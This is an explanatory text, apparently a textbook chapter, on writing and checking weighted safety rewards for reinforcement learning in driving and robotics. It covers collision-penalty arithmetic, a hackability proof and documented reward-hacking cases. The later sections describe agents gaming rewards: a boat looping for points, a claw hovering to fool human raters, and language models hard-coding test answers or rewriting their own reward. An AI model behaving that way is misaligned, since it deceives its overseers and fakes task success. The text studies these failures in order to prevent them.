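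A later Waymo experiment gives exact figures for the collision weight. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for simulated traffic by behavior cloning, then fine-tuned it with a simple policy gradient method. The reward penalized collisions and distance from the recorded position, with one of four weights on the collision penalty. A higher collision score means collisions in the simulated traffic match the recordings more closely.

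| Policy | Collision score | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned only | 0.544 | 6.33 m |
| Fine-tuned, weight 0 | 0.834 | 2.41 m |
| Fine-tuned, weight 2 | 0.863 | 2.44 m |
| Fine-tuned, weight 5 | 0.844 | 2.84 m |
| Fine-tuned, weight 10 | 0.831 | 3.06 m |

The heaviest collision penalty gave a slightly worse collision score than no penalty. Peng and colleagues suspect that collisions are a sparse, noisy signal, while distance from the recording gives useful feedback at every step. Raising the collision penalty makes the noisy signal a larger part of the reward.

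Training without any collision penalty achieved about nine-tenths of the best improvement in the collision score. Practice in simulation, with a reward for staying near the recordings, was enough to stop most of the drifting that caused crashes. In Apollo World, by contrast, the supervised stage had already given the policy that kind of practice, and collisions hardly changed until PPO. The benefit of a safety reward therefore depends on what the earlier stages have fixed. A designer can check this by running the second stage once with the safety weights set to zero.

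### What the collision rates leave out

Both systems had fewer collisions in scenes that weren't used for training. This is evidence that fine-tuning can teach a policy to avoid the events its reward penalises, but much weaker evidence that it makes driving safer in general. BC-SAC's failure rate counts only collisions and road departures, the same two events its reward covers, and most of Apollo World's measures also correspond to reward terms. Each study has one measure that its reward doesn't directly include. Apollo World's road users reached more of their goals, but BC-SAC's car made less progress than the cloned one. Baidu's penalty for slow travel may explain part of the difference.

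Lu and colleagues categorized 40 failures from each policy. Seven of BC-SAC's were collisions after it wrongly moved into another lane, compared with none of MGAIL's. The sample is small, but it suggests that lane-keeping may also have changed. The reward had no term for keeping to the correct lane. Newer systems have the same kind of gap. *AXE* (2026) describes a driving policy fine-tuned with PPO that can run a red light because its planner's training labels omit the light's state.

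Recent driving research still often optimises something close to the final test. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) used PPO to raise a cloned policy's driving score from 18.43 to 39.89, but they acknowledge that the best policy for their reward is also the best for the benchmark. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) looked beyond the reward by testing driving policies on degraded camera images. When a cloned policy already handled such images well, fine-tuning it with standard GRPO made it less robust. On blurred images, the fine-tuned policy made more progress but left less time to avoid a collision and caused more crashes. Each change was under one point on a 100-point scale, but an evaluation on clear images would have missed them all.

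The simulated traffic also affects the results. In BC-SAC's tests, other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react, so if the car slowed down where the human driver hadn't, a vehicle behind might hit it. Fifteen of BC-SAC's 40 classified failures were collisions of this sort, compared with six of MGAIL's. *AETHER* (2026) measured the same problem with four newer driving systems. When recorded traffic was replaced with traffic that reacts, collisions that weren't the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 episodes. Collisions that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that could be chance.

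Reactive traffic can have the opposite flaw of getting out of the car's way too readily. With Baidu's robotaxi software driving the ego vehicle, 92.32% of ordinary scenes passed without a collision when the other road users followed recordings, and 98.94% when they reacted. Some of that improvement surely comes from removing artificial crashes, but road users trained to avoid collisions may also prevent crashes that the robotaxi's mistakes would otherwise cause. Baidu can make these road users more or less assertive. In a set of dense traffic scenes, the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.1% at the most conservative setting, 3.8% by default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. Baidu's team acknowledges that it still needs a reliable way to tell the driving policy's errors from unrealistic responses by surrounding traffic.

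## Writing and checking a hand-weighted safety reward

Baidu deducted 10 points for a collision, and Waymo applied a per-metre penalty for coming too close to other vehicles. Neither penalty means much alone, because reinforcement learning optimizes the total reward. A weight sets how much of one reward term makes up for a given amount of another, and designers can check this trade-off with arithmetic before training.

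### The corridor robot's exchange rates

Suppose the designers give the delivery robot +1 for each metre of progress, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. A collision then cancels the reward for 10 metres of progress and carries the same penalty as 1,000 steps (100 seconds) of delay. The table shows the total reward for whole runs, with a limit of 500 steps and no discounting.

| Run | Progress | Collision | Time | Return |
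|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the far end in 200 steps | +20 | 0 | −2 | 18 |
| Crashes halfway, after 100 steps | +10 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Stands still for 500 steps | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Crashing scores 4 points more than staying put. The reward for progress before the crash exactly offsets the collision penalty, and ending the run early avoids 4 points of time penalty.

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its term. If the robot's software logged progress in centimetres and the designers left the weight at 1, travelling the corridor would add 2,000 points and the collision penalty would hardly matter. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give an example from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its original reward gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 times the collision damage, which they describe as running from 0 to 1.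 On that scale, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Such a small weight would make sense only if the damage values were very large.

A term's effect also depends on whether it applies at every step or once per event. CIRL, a 2018 driving system in the same paper, gave the car a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour ten times a second, and deducted 100 once for hitting a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car regains those 100 points in under 0.2 seconds. Per-step penalties can also encourage a robot to hurry. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 for each step within half a metre of a person. If it passes someone at 1 metre per second, it spends about 10 steps in that range and loses 1 point. At 2 metres per second, it loses only half a point.

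Rare events also have little effect on the average return. If the robot collides on one trip in 100, the collision term lowers that average by only 0.1.

The length of a run acts as another hidden weight. If a trolley blocks the robot halfway through a run with a 500-step limit, waiting loses 4 more points and ramming the trolley loses 10. With a 2,000-step limit, waiting loses 19, so ramming scores higher even though the weights are the same. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn of this failure in driving. Adding a constant to every step's reward can also reverse a ranking. An extra 0.02 per step changes the three returns in the table to 22, 1 and 5, which ranks parking above crashing but also rewards the robot for taking longer.

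In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests judging a discount factor by how long a reward takes to lose 90% of its value. At ten steps a second, that is 2.2 seconds with γ = 0.9, 23 seconds with γ = 0.99 and nearly 4 minutes with γ = 0.999. CIRL used 0.9, so a 100-point collision penalty five seconds away counted for about half a point. Knox recommends leaving the discount out of the definition of success for any task that ends, and treating γ purely as a setting of the learning algorithm.

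Finally, the training software may change the rewards. Some implementations clip each reward to between −1 and 1 to stabilise learning. This would reduce the robot's collision penalty from 10 to 1 but leave the reward of 0.1 for each step of progress the same. One metre of progress would then offset a collision.

### Choosing a collision penalty from an acceptable risk

Designers can work backwards from the risk they would accept. They first remove the time penalty, so that waiting doesn't lower the score. A successful trip then scores 20, parking scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 10 − C, where C is the collision penalty. With C = 10, a crash halfway scores the same as parking.

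Suppose the designers decide that the robot should stay parked if it would crash more than once in 1,000 trips. At exactly that rate, driving and parking should have the same expected return:

$$0.999 \times 20 + 0.001 \times (10 - C) = 0$$

This gives C = 19,990, almost 2,000 times the original guess. For any crash probability q, the break-even penalty is

$$C = 10 + \frac{20(1-q)}{q}$$

so one crash in 10 trips corresponds to a penalty of 190, and one in 100 to 1,990.

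The same penalty also affects everyday choices about speed, not just extreme ones like parking. If the time cost is restored, saving five seconds earns 0.5. Under the original weights, a crash halfway scores 19 points less than a successful trip, so hurrying to save five seconds raises the expected reward if it causes fewer than one extra crash in 38 trips. With C = 19,990, it does so only if it causes fewer than one in about 40,000.

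Even this penalty may be too small. A robot that makes 100 trips a day and crashes once in 1,000 trips hits something every ten days on average. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which makes a bad trade-off between outcomes easier to notice. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a delivery is worth $2, each of its 20 points is worth 10 cents, and a penalty of 19,990 points is about $2,000 per collision. That might be fair for a bruise but is too low for a broken hip. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly criticize driving rewards that give the same fixed penalty to a slow bump and a fast collision with a pedestrian.

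With a penalty this large, a policy that crashes once in 10 trips has an expected return of −1,980, so PPO would train it to stay parked. A policy that crashes once in 5,000 trips has an expected return of 16 and would keep driving. The break-even rate is one crash in 1,000 trips. A network with random weights will almost certainly crash more often than that at the start of training, but one cloned from competent operators may crash less often. The designers should measure the cloned policy's crash rate before choosing C. About 3,000 simulated trips without a crash would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

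### Eight checks for a written reward

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into eight checks. The examples in the last column apply them to the corridor.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving instead of an outcome | A bonus for staying in the middle, even when someone is standing there |
| Preference order | People agree that one run is better, but it scores lower | Crashing scores −1 and parking scores −5 |
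| Risk tolerance | The break-even crash rate is higher than people would accept | A penalty of 190 breaks even at one crash in 10 trips |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy repeats bad behaviour that the reward pays for | Driving in circles to collect progress again and again |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | Frightening people without touching them |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty that includes repairs, plus a repair-cost penalty |
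| Trial-and-error design | Designers change the reward because the policy learned badly | Halving the collision penalty to get the robot moving |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits the discount, step length or ending rules | Reporting −0.01 per step but not ten steps a second |

Failing any of the top four checks shows a fault in the reward. The other four are warnings that call for a closer look.

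To check for shaping, designers separate reward terms that measure outcomes from terms that advise the robot how to behave. If designers care about both energy use and collisions, a policy that uses more energy to avoid a collision can be better overall. But if the reward includes a bonus for keeping to the middle of the corridor, a policy may collect that bonus while doing worse on something the designers care about. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward first and keeping any shaping in a separate function, so that designers can plot the two returns separately. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, as a later section explains.

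Even progress can be a poor measure of the outcome. Suppose one robot always stops halfway, and another completes half its deliveries and stays at its base for the rest. Both average 10 points for progress, but the first never delivers anything. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among its reward terms a bonus for each time step without a collision, which a parked car can collect indefinitely.

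### What the audit of driving rewards found

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in detail. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount, step length and rules for ending an episode, so they had to get the missing information from the papers' authors. They were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. For the eight shaped rewards they studied closely, no paper clearly separated the shaping from the true reward.

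For nine rewards, it was possible to estimate the return of a successful drive, a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash a higher return than parking. The original CARLA reward gave the crash 501 points and parking 0. Another reward deducted 50 for a collision and the same amount for running out of time. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

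The other two rewards scored crashing below parking, but a policy could crash often and still outscore a parked car. The stricter of the two came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and scored driving above parking as long as the policy crashed less than about once per kilometre. Driving would outscore parking even for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. None of the nine rewards required a policy to crash less often than that teenager to outscore parking.

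These estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers applied during training. Different assumptions would change the figures, but many of the gaps are far too large for the ranking to change.

Some newer rewards have similar exchange rates. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies with PPO under two rewards. The simpler one gave 2 for reaching the goal and deducted 0.5 for a collision, and the more complex one raised the deduction to 3. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gave 25 for arrival and deducted 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The table compares these with the two better rewards from the audit. For the newer rewards, it includes only arrival and one trip-ending collision, and a parked car scores zero.

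| Reward | Success | Parked | Crash | Break-even crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues, crossing junctions (2018) | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 17% |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 4% |
| Urban driving, pedestrian or cyclist (2025) | 25 | 0 | −15 | 63% |
| Self-play, simple (2026) | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 80% |
| Self-play, complex (2026) | 2 | 0 | −3 | 40% |
| Corridor robot, revised | 20 | 0 | −19,980 | 0.1% |

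(For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, but their break-even point matches the −2,342 that the reward formula gives.)

A policy trained with one of these rewards may crash less often than the break-even rate. All of them score a safe arrival above a crash, so the policy may learn to drive safely if that takes little extra time. A lenient penalty does the most harm when driving safely takes much longer, such as when the robot has to slow down at every half-open door in case someone steps out.

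In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) show that better reward terms can help even without a strict exchange rate between safety and progress. They scaled every driving term from zero to one and ranked the terms by priority, with smaller weights at lower levels. They added a continuous penalty for risky closeness to other vehicles, increased the collision penalty with speed, and removed the penalty for running out of time. In simulated junctions without traffic lights, collision rates fell by an average of 21% compared with other rewards. However, arrival adds up to 1 to the reward and a full-speed crash subtracts 1, so the break-even crash rate on those two terms alone is 50%. They chose the overall weight on these terms by experiment. The continuous penalty gives the policy feedback before a crash, but it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable.

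### The argument for a lenient penalty

A heavy collision penalty can stop a policy from learning to drive, because a parked car collects no driving experience. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that, among the driving systems it used for comparison, a reward with only a collision penalty led to policies that barely moved, and one dominated by large safety penalties often led to overcautious driving. The collision-only result is weaker evidence than it looks, because that reward gave the car no reason to move. Waymo's test of four collision weights supports the objection to heavy penalties more directly, since the heaviest weight gave a slightly worse collision score than no penalty.

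Knox and colleagues reply that the acceptable risk to a pedestrian doesn't depend on how well the current policy drives, even though the right penalty for learning does. They suggest starting from a good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value, so that the lenient penalty is only temporary shaping and the final policy trains on the true reward.

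The break-even formula shows how fast to raise the corridor robot's crash penalty, C. If the cloned policy crashes once in 10 trips, C has to start below 190. If training brings the rate down to one in 100, C can rise to just under 1,990, and once the rate is safely below one in 1,000, C can reach 19,990. If the crash rate stops improving on the way, the robot isn't ready, and leaving the penalty at the last value that kept it moving would hide that.

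*CORAL* (2026) changes the weights in its driving reward across training stages. Its bonus for reaching the goal also grows, by 40% of the base amount per stage. If the crash penalty didn't grow at least as fast, the reward would allow more risk in later stages, so designers using such a schedule should recalculate the break-even rate at each stage.

Raising C gradually doesn't solve every problem with large penalties. At one crash in 5,000 trips and C = 19,990, the robot's average return is 16, but the standard deviation is about 283. Estimating the average with a standard error of 1 point would take around 80,000 trips. Most batches contain no crash, but when one does occur, it can outweigh everything else in the batch. If the software rescales returns to a standard size, the rare crashes set the scale and the progress signal almost disappears. Without rescaling, a KL penalty chosen for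 the original reward becomes far too weak to limit policy changes that affect collisions.

So the objection is right about the difficulty of learning, but it doesn't justify defining success by a lenient penalty. Designers can train with whatever reward works, as long as they use the strict reward to choose between the resulting policies.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers choose weights by training a policy, watching it and adjusting the numbers. All eight author teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

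A reward that works in one training set-up can fail in another. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Researchers trained agents with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. They also compared rankings of a smaller set of 107 rewards across learning algorithms. The correlation was −0.04 between the PPO and DDQN rankings, and 0.25 between the rankings from PPO and A2C, which are more closely related algorithms. Good performance in one training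 run is therefore weak evidence that a weight describes the task correctly.

The researchers then gave 30 experts an hour to train the best agent they could. The experts tried about four rewards each, on average. Of the 30 final rewards, 53% failed to encode the task: in some layouts, the policy that maximized the expert's reward did worse than the policy that maximized the number of fed steps. Most of these rewards failed only when food and water were far apart, so an expert who tested an easy layout could miss the fault.

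The usual mistake was to rate how good each situation was without adding up the rewards over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, which collects 0.3 at every step, even though the order of the values seems sensible. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes for it has a 61% chance of getting thirsty on the way, and then loses 1 point per step while it walks back. The corridor robot's original reward has the same fault, because −10 for a collision and −0.01 for a step look right until they are added up over a whole run.

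Booth and colleagues also report that, of the experts who had tried more than one reward and whose rewards worked in easy layouts, 68% overfitted their rewards to their training set-up. This figure deserves less weight because it counts anyone whose earlier reward beat their final one by a set margin under any of three standard algorithms, even if the expert had used a different one, and the margin was equivalent to only four more steps spent fed in a 200-step episode. All the experiments also used the same small, artificial task.

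Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and for cases where watching a policy teaches the designers something new about what they want. If the corridor robot learns to brush past people's sleeves, the designers can add a term for close passes, which they had overlooked. But if they cut the collision penalty because the robot hesitates, they are changing the task to make it easier to learn.

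Language models can now automate this process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a language model writes several rewards, trains a policy on each, keeps the best and revises it. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted their coefficients. Automation makes the search faster, but the result still depends on the score used to choose the best reward. One policy for a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

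### Scoring a reward against people's preferences

Preference tests can guide tuning without any training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many such tests into one number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of runs, and the designer ranks the same runs by their return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

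$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

The set can include gambles as well as single runs, which adds the test of risk tolerance. For the corridor, the designers might rank a successful trip first, followed by a policy that crashes once in 5,000 trips, parking, a policy that crashes once in 10 trips, and a certain crash. The original reward orders eight of the ten pairs correctly and scores 0.6. Its two errors are placing parking below the one-in-10 policy and below the certain crash. The revised reward with C = 19,990 orders all ten pairs correctly and scores 1. Because the coefficient counts every pair equally, two trivial errors would also give 0.6, so designers of a safety reward should read the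 list of failed pairs as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The expert ranking came from the real task score, so it was more consistent than a person's judgement would be.

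In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later used human preferences and a harder task. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. All 11 could see pairs of videos, the return of each run, and which run the expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and one complete success and four complete failures would be enough to give the 20% average. Tuning was also slow, averaging 44 weight changes per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

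The result depends on which runs people rank. Ordinary successful trips reveal little about a collision penalty, so the set should include crashes, near misses, long waits and parked robots. Scenes that look difficult aren't always the most informative. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a search for test scenes that expose flaws in a driving reward. One useful scene was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the flawed reward led to a crash.

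People also need enough information to judge each run. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters judged task completion from video. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark for simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for care tasks. Contact force is hard to see on video. For the corridor, the designers should show the robot's speed and its distance from people alongside each clip, and ask some corridor users to rank the runs.

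## How a policy exploits a weighted reward

Designers who check a reward against ranked runs test it only on behaviour that somebody thought of. PPO tries many thousands of variations, and it can go wrong wherever the written reward ranks two policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) bases its formal definition on such pairs.

### What makes a reward hackable

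Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the written reward and J₂ its expected return under the true objective. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the written reward but lowers performance on the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

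Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the written reward but lower on the true one. If it gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the others, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Equal weights are also hackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, because cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (worth 3).

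These examples assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can act at random, even the safe case can be hacked. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the written reward and 1 on the true one. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the written reward and halves the true one.

### Why nearly every pair is hackable

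Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their argument uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy π takes that action there, with later visits discounted. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

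1. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with the same return lie on a flat surface, because the return is a weighted sum of the coordinates.
2. Take a policy that gives every action some probability. Small changes to its probabilities can move its point a little way in any direction that the environment allows.
3. Through that point, draw the surface of equal written return and the surface of equal true return. If they cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where the written return is higher and the true return is lower. By step 2, some policy lies in that wedge, so the rewards are hackable.
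4. Unhackable rewards must therefore share the same surface and rise on the same side of it. Linearity makes all the other surfaces parallel to this one, so the two rewards rank every policy identically.

For the delivery robot, suppose the true objective is 1 point per metre minus 3 per close pass, but the designers deduct only 2 per close pass. A small change that adds 0.10 metres and 0.04 close passes raises the written return by 0.02 and lowers the true return by 0.02. If the designers deducted 2.99, a very narrow range of changes would still raise the written return while lowering the true one.

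The only two exceptions are when one of the rewards is constant, so the policy learns nothing from it, and when both rewards rank all policies the same way, as happens if a designer doubles every weight.

Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't make a reward unhackable, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. The same reasoning applies to the set of all policies within a small KL divergence of a cloned policy, provided that the cloned policy gives every action some probability. Limiting the divergence can keep the damage small, but it can't make the reward unhackable.

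For a finite list of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, however, every true reward has an unhackable written reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward towards its opposite produces one, because two policies must tie before they swap places in the ranking. At the first tie, some policies that the true reward ranks differently are now equal, but no pair has been reversed. Designers who choose between ten saved checkpoints have a finite list, but their own reward may still be hackable, because the theorem shows only that some unhackable reward exists for the list.

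The definition is very strict. It counts a pair of policies however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach them. It also counts pairs where the low-scoring policy does some unexpected good, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which Skalse and colleagues point out is unlikely. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. But the theorem rules out tuning the weights until they are approximately right and then treating the reward as safe to maximise without limit.

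### The argument over the word "hacking"

Knox and colleagues object that "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame an agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues use "reward hacking" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), but they agree about the agent, writing that from its point of view an exploit is "simply how the environment works". DeepMind (2020) uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying someone else's homework. The paper that defined hackability uses "reward hacking" in its abstract, but the NeurIPS conference lists it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

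The designer isn't entirely to blame either. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of surprising behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) say that experienced developers expect most rewards to have loopholes. They recommend distrusting a new reward even after extensive testing.

Researchers also disagree about what the term covers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates *reward gaming*, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, from *reward tampering*, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. Skalse and colleagues find this distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state records its effects.

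Alex Turner argues in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that the reward hacking observed in language models is almost all specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests, and doesn't show a model pursuing reward for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* adds that a model can cheat on a task described in its prompt even if no faulty reward ever reinforced cheating, for instance after training on documents about reward hacking. The delivery robot has no prompt, so its designers are concerned with reward hacking in the narrower sense, where training reinforces bad behaviour because the written reward scores it highly.

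### Why competent designers write exploitable rewards

Amodei and colleagues also reject the idea that each bad reward is just one designer's mistake. They trace reward hacking to six general causes:

- **Imperfect perception.** If a cleaning robot's reward depends on how little mess it sees, it can close its eyes.
- **Complexity.** The more complicated the system, the likelier it is to contain a bug that pays.
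- **Abstract goals.** A neural network that has learned to judge success may give very high scores to peculiar inputs.
- **Goodhart's law.** A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so under strong optimisation. A robot whose reward rises with its use of cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain.
- **Feedback loops.** An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, whatever their merits.
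- **Physical embedding.** Some piece of equipment has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it.

Sorting exploits by what the policy collects or avoids also helps identify which part of the weighted sum to change.

### Loops, early endings and lingering

A policy may get more reward from collecting a bonus repeatedly than from finishing the task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the in-game score as the reward, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues recount that the trained boat circled in a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. In a StarCraft II benchmark, the reward counted damage to enemy units, including their shields, which regenerate. The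 trained units let the shields recover so that they could damage them again.

The corridor robot's original reward has this fault if it gives 1 point per metre forward and deducts nothing for reversing. Rolling one metre forward and one metre back takes 20 steps and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points. In 500 steps the robot can do this 25 times and collect 20 points, more than the 18 for a delivery. If reversing instead lost 1 point per metre, each loop would score −0.2. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping rewards, and say the cap may need to apply to the total instead of each step. Capping the robot's total progress reward at 20 would also work here, because 500 steps of shuttling would then score only 15 points.

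Penalties at every step create the opposite incentive, to end the episode. The previous section's robot, for example, rams a trolley because waiting would lose more points. Highway-env, a set of simplified driving simulators, forbids negative rewards because, according to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, they may lead an agent to cause a collision if it can't find a satisfactory way to continue. The page also says that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the corridor robot's returns showed that this is true only if the policy can't affect how long the episode lasts.

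Positive rewards at every step can make a policy delay finishing its task. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, found this while testing the collision avoidance of a factory delivery robot. They used PPO to train a simulated worker to expose flaws by getting the robot to hit him. A collision earned the worker between 100 and 200 points. At each step without a collision, he earned $e^{-d}$ if the robot was moving, where d is his distance from the robot in metres.

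The worker often learned to walk in front of the robot until its laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, step aside so that it started again, and repeat this until time ran out. A collision is worth over 100 times as much reward as any single moment near the robot, so this is the better strategy only if the worker can keep it up for more than 100 steps, or if training hasn't found a way to cause a collision. Huck and colleagues first added a rule that ended such episodes, which helped but didn't stop the behaviour. They then gave reward only at the end of each episode, based on its riskiest moment. After that they saw no more reward hacking, and PPO found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 configurations, compared with 19 before.

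That remedy suits a tester, who needs only one collision, but it would be a poor choice for the corridor robot's own reward. If the designers penalised only the worst moment of each trip, any milder near miss after a bad one would add no penalty.

### Faulty measurements and faulty simulators

A reward can have sensible terms and weights and still fail because it measures the wrong thing. In an OpenAI experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched video clips of a simulated robot claw, all filmed from one angle, and judged in which clip the claw came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Similarly, if the corridor robot can detect contact only at its front bumper, it gets no penalty for swinging its rear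 into someone, however large C is.

A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy for the game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The policy learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and sometimes put out fireballs as they formed. Neither would work in the real game. Changing the reward weights would not have fixed this, because the reward for surviving was reasonable. A driving policy could similarly exploit simulated traffic that yields too readily.

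Most exploits are probably less conspicuous than these. One racing car in the audit by Knox and colleagues missed the fastest line because it was rewarded for keeping to the centre of the track. Roach, a driving policy covered in a later section, waited at green lights. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in published driving research, but they suspect that designers had found and removed such loopholes during trial and error. Published papers may therefore understate how often first drafts of a reward fail.

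### Pan and colleagues' experiments

The cases so far were found by accident, so we can't use them to estimate how often a faulty reward does harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this systematically. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID-19 outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on nine faulty versions of these rewards and measured each policy's faulty and true reward.

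There were three types of fault. A *misweighting* includes the right outcomes but gives them the wrong relative importance. An *ontological* fault uses the wrong quantities to represent the goal. A *scope* fault measures the right quantity in too small an area or over too short a time. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and whether it fell suddenly.

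| Task | Fault in the written reward | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
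| COVID-19 | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of overall cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

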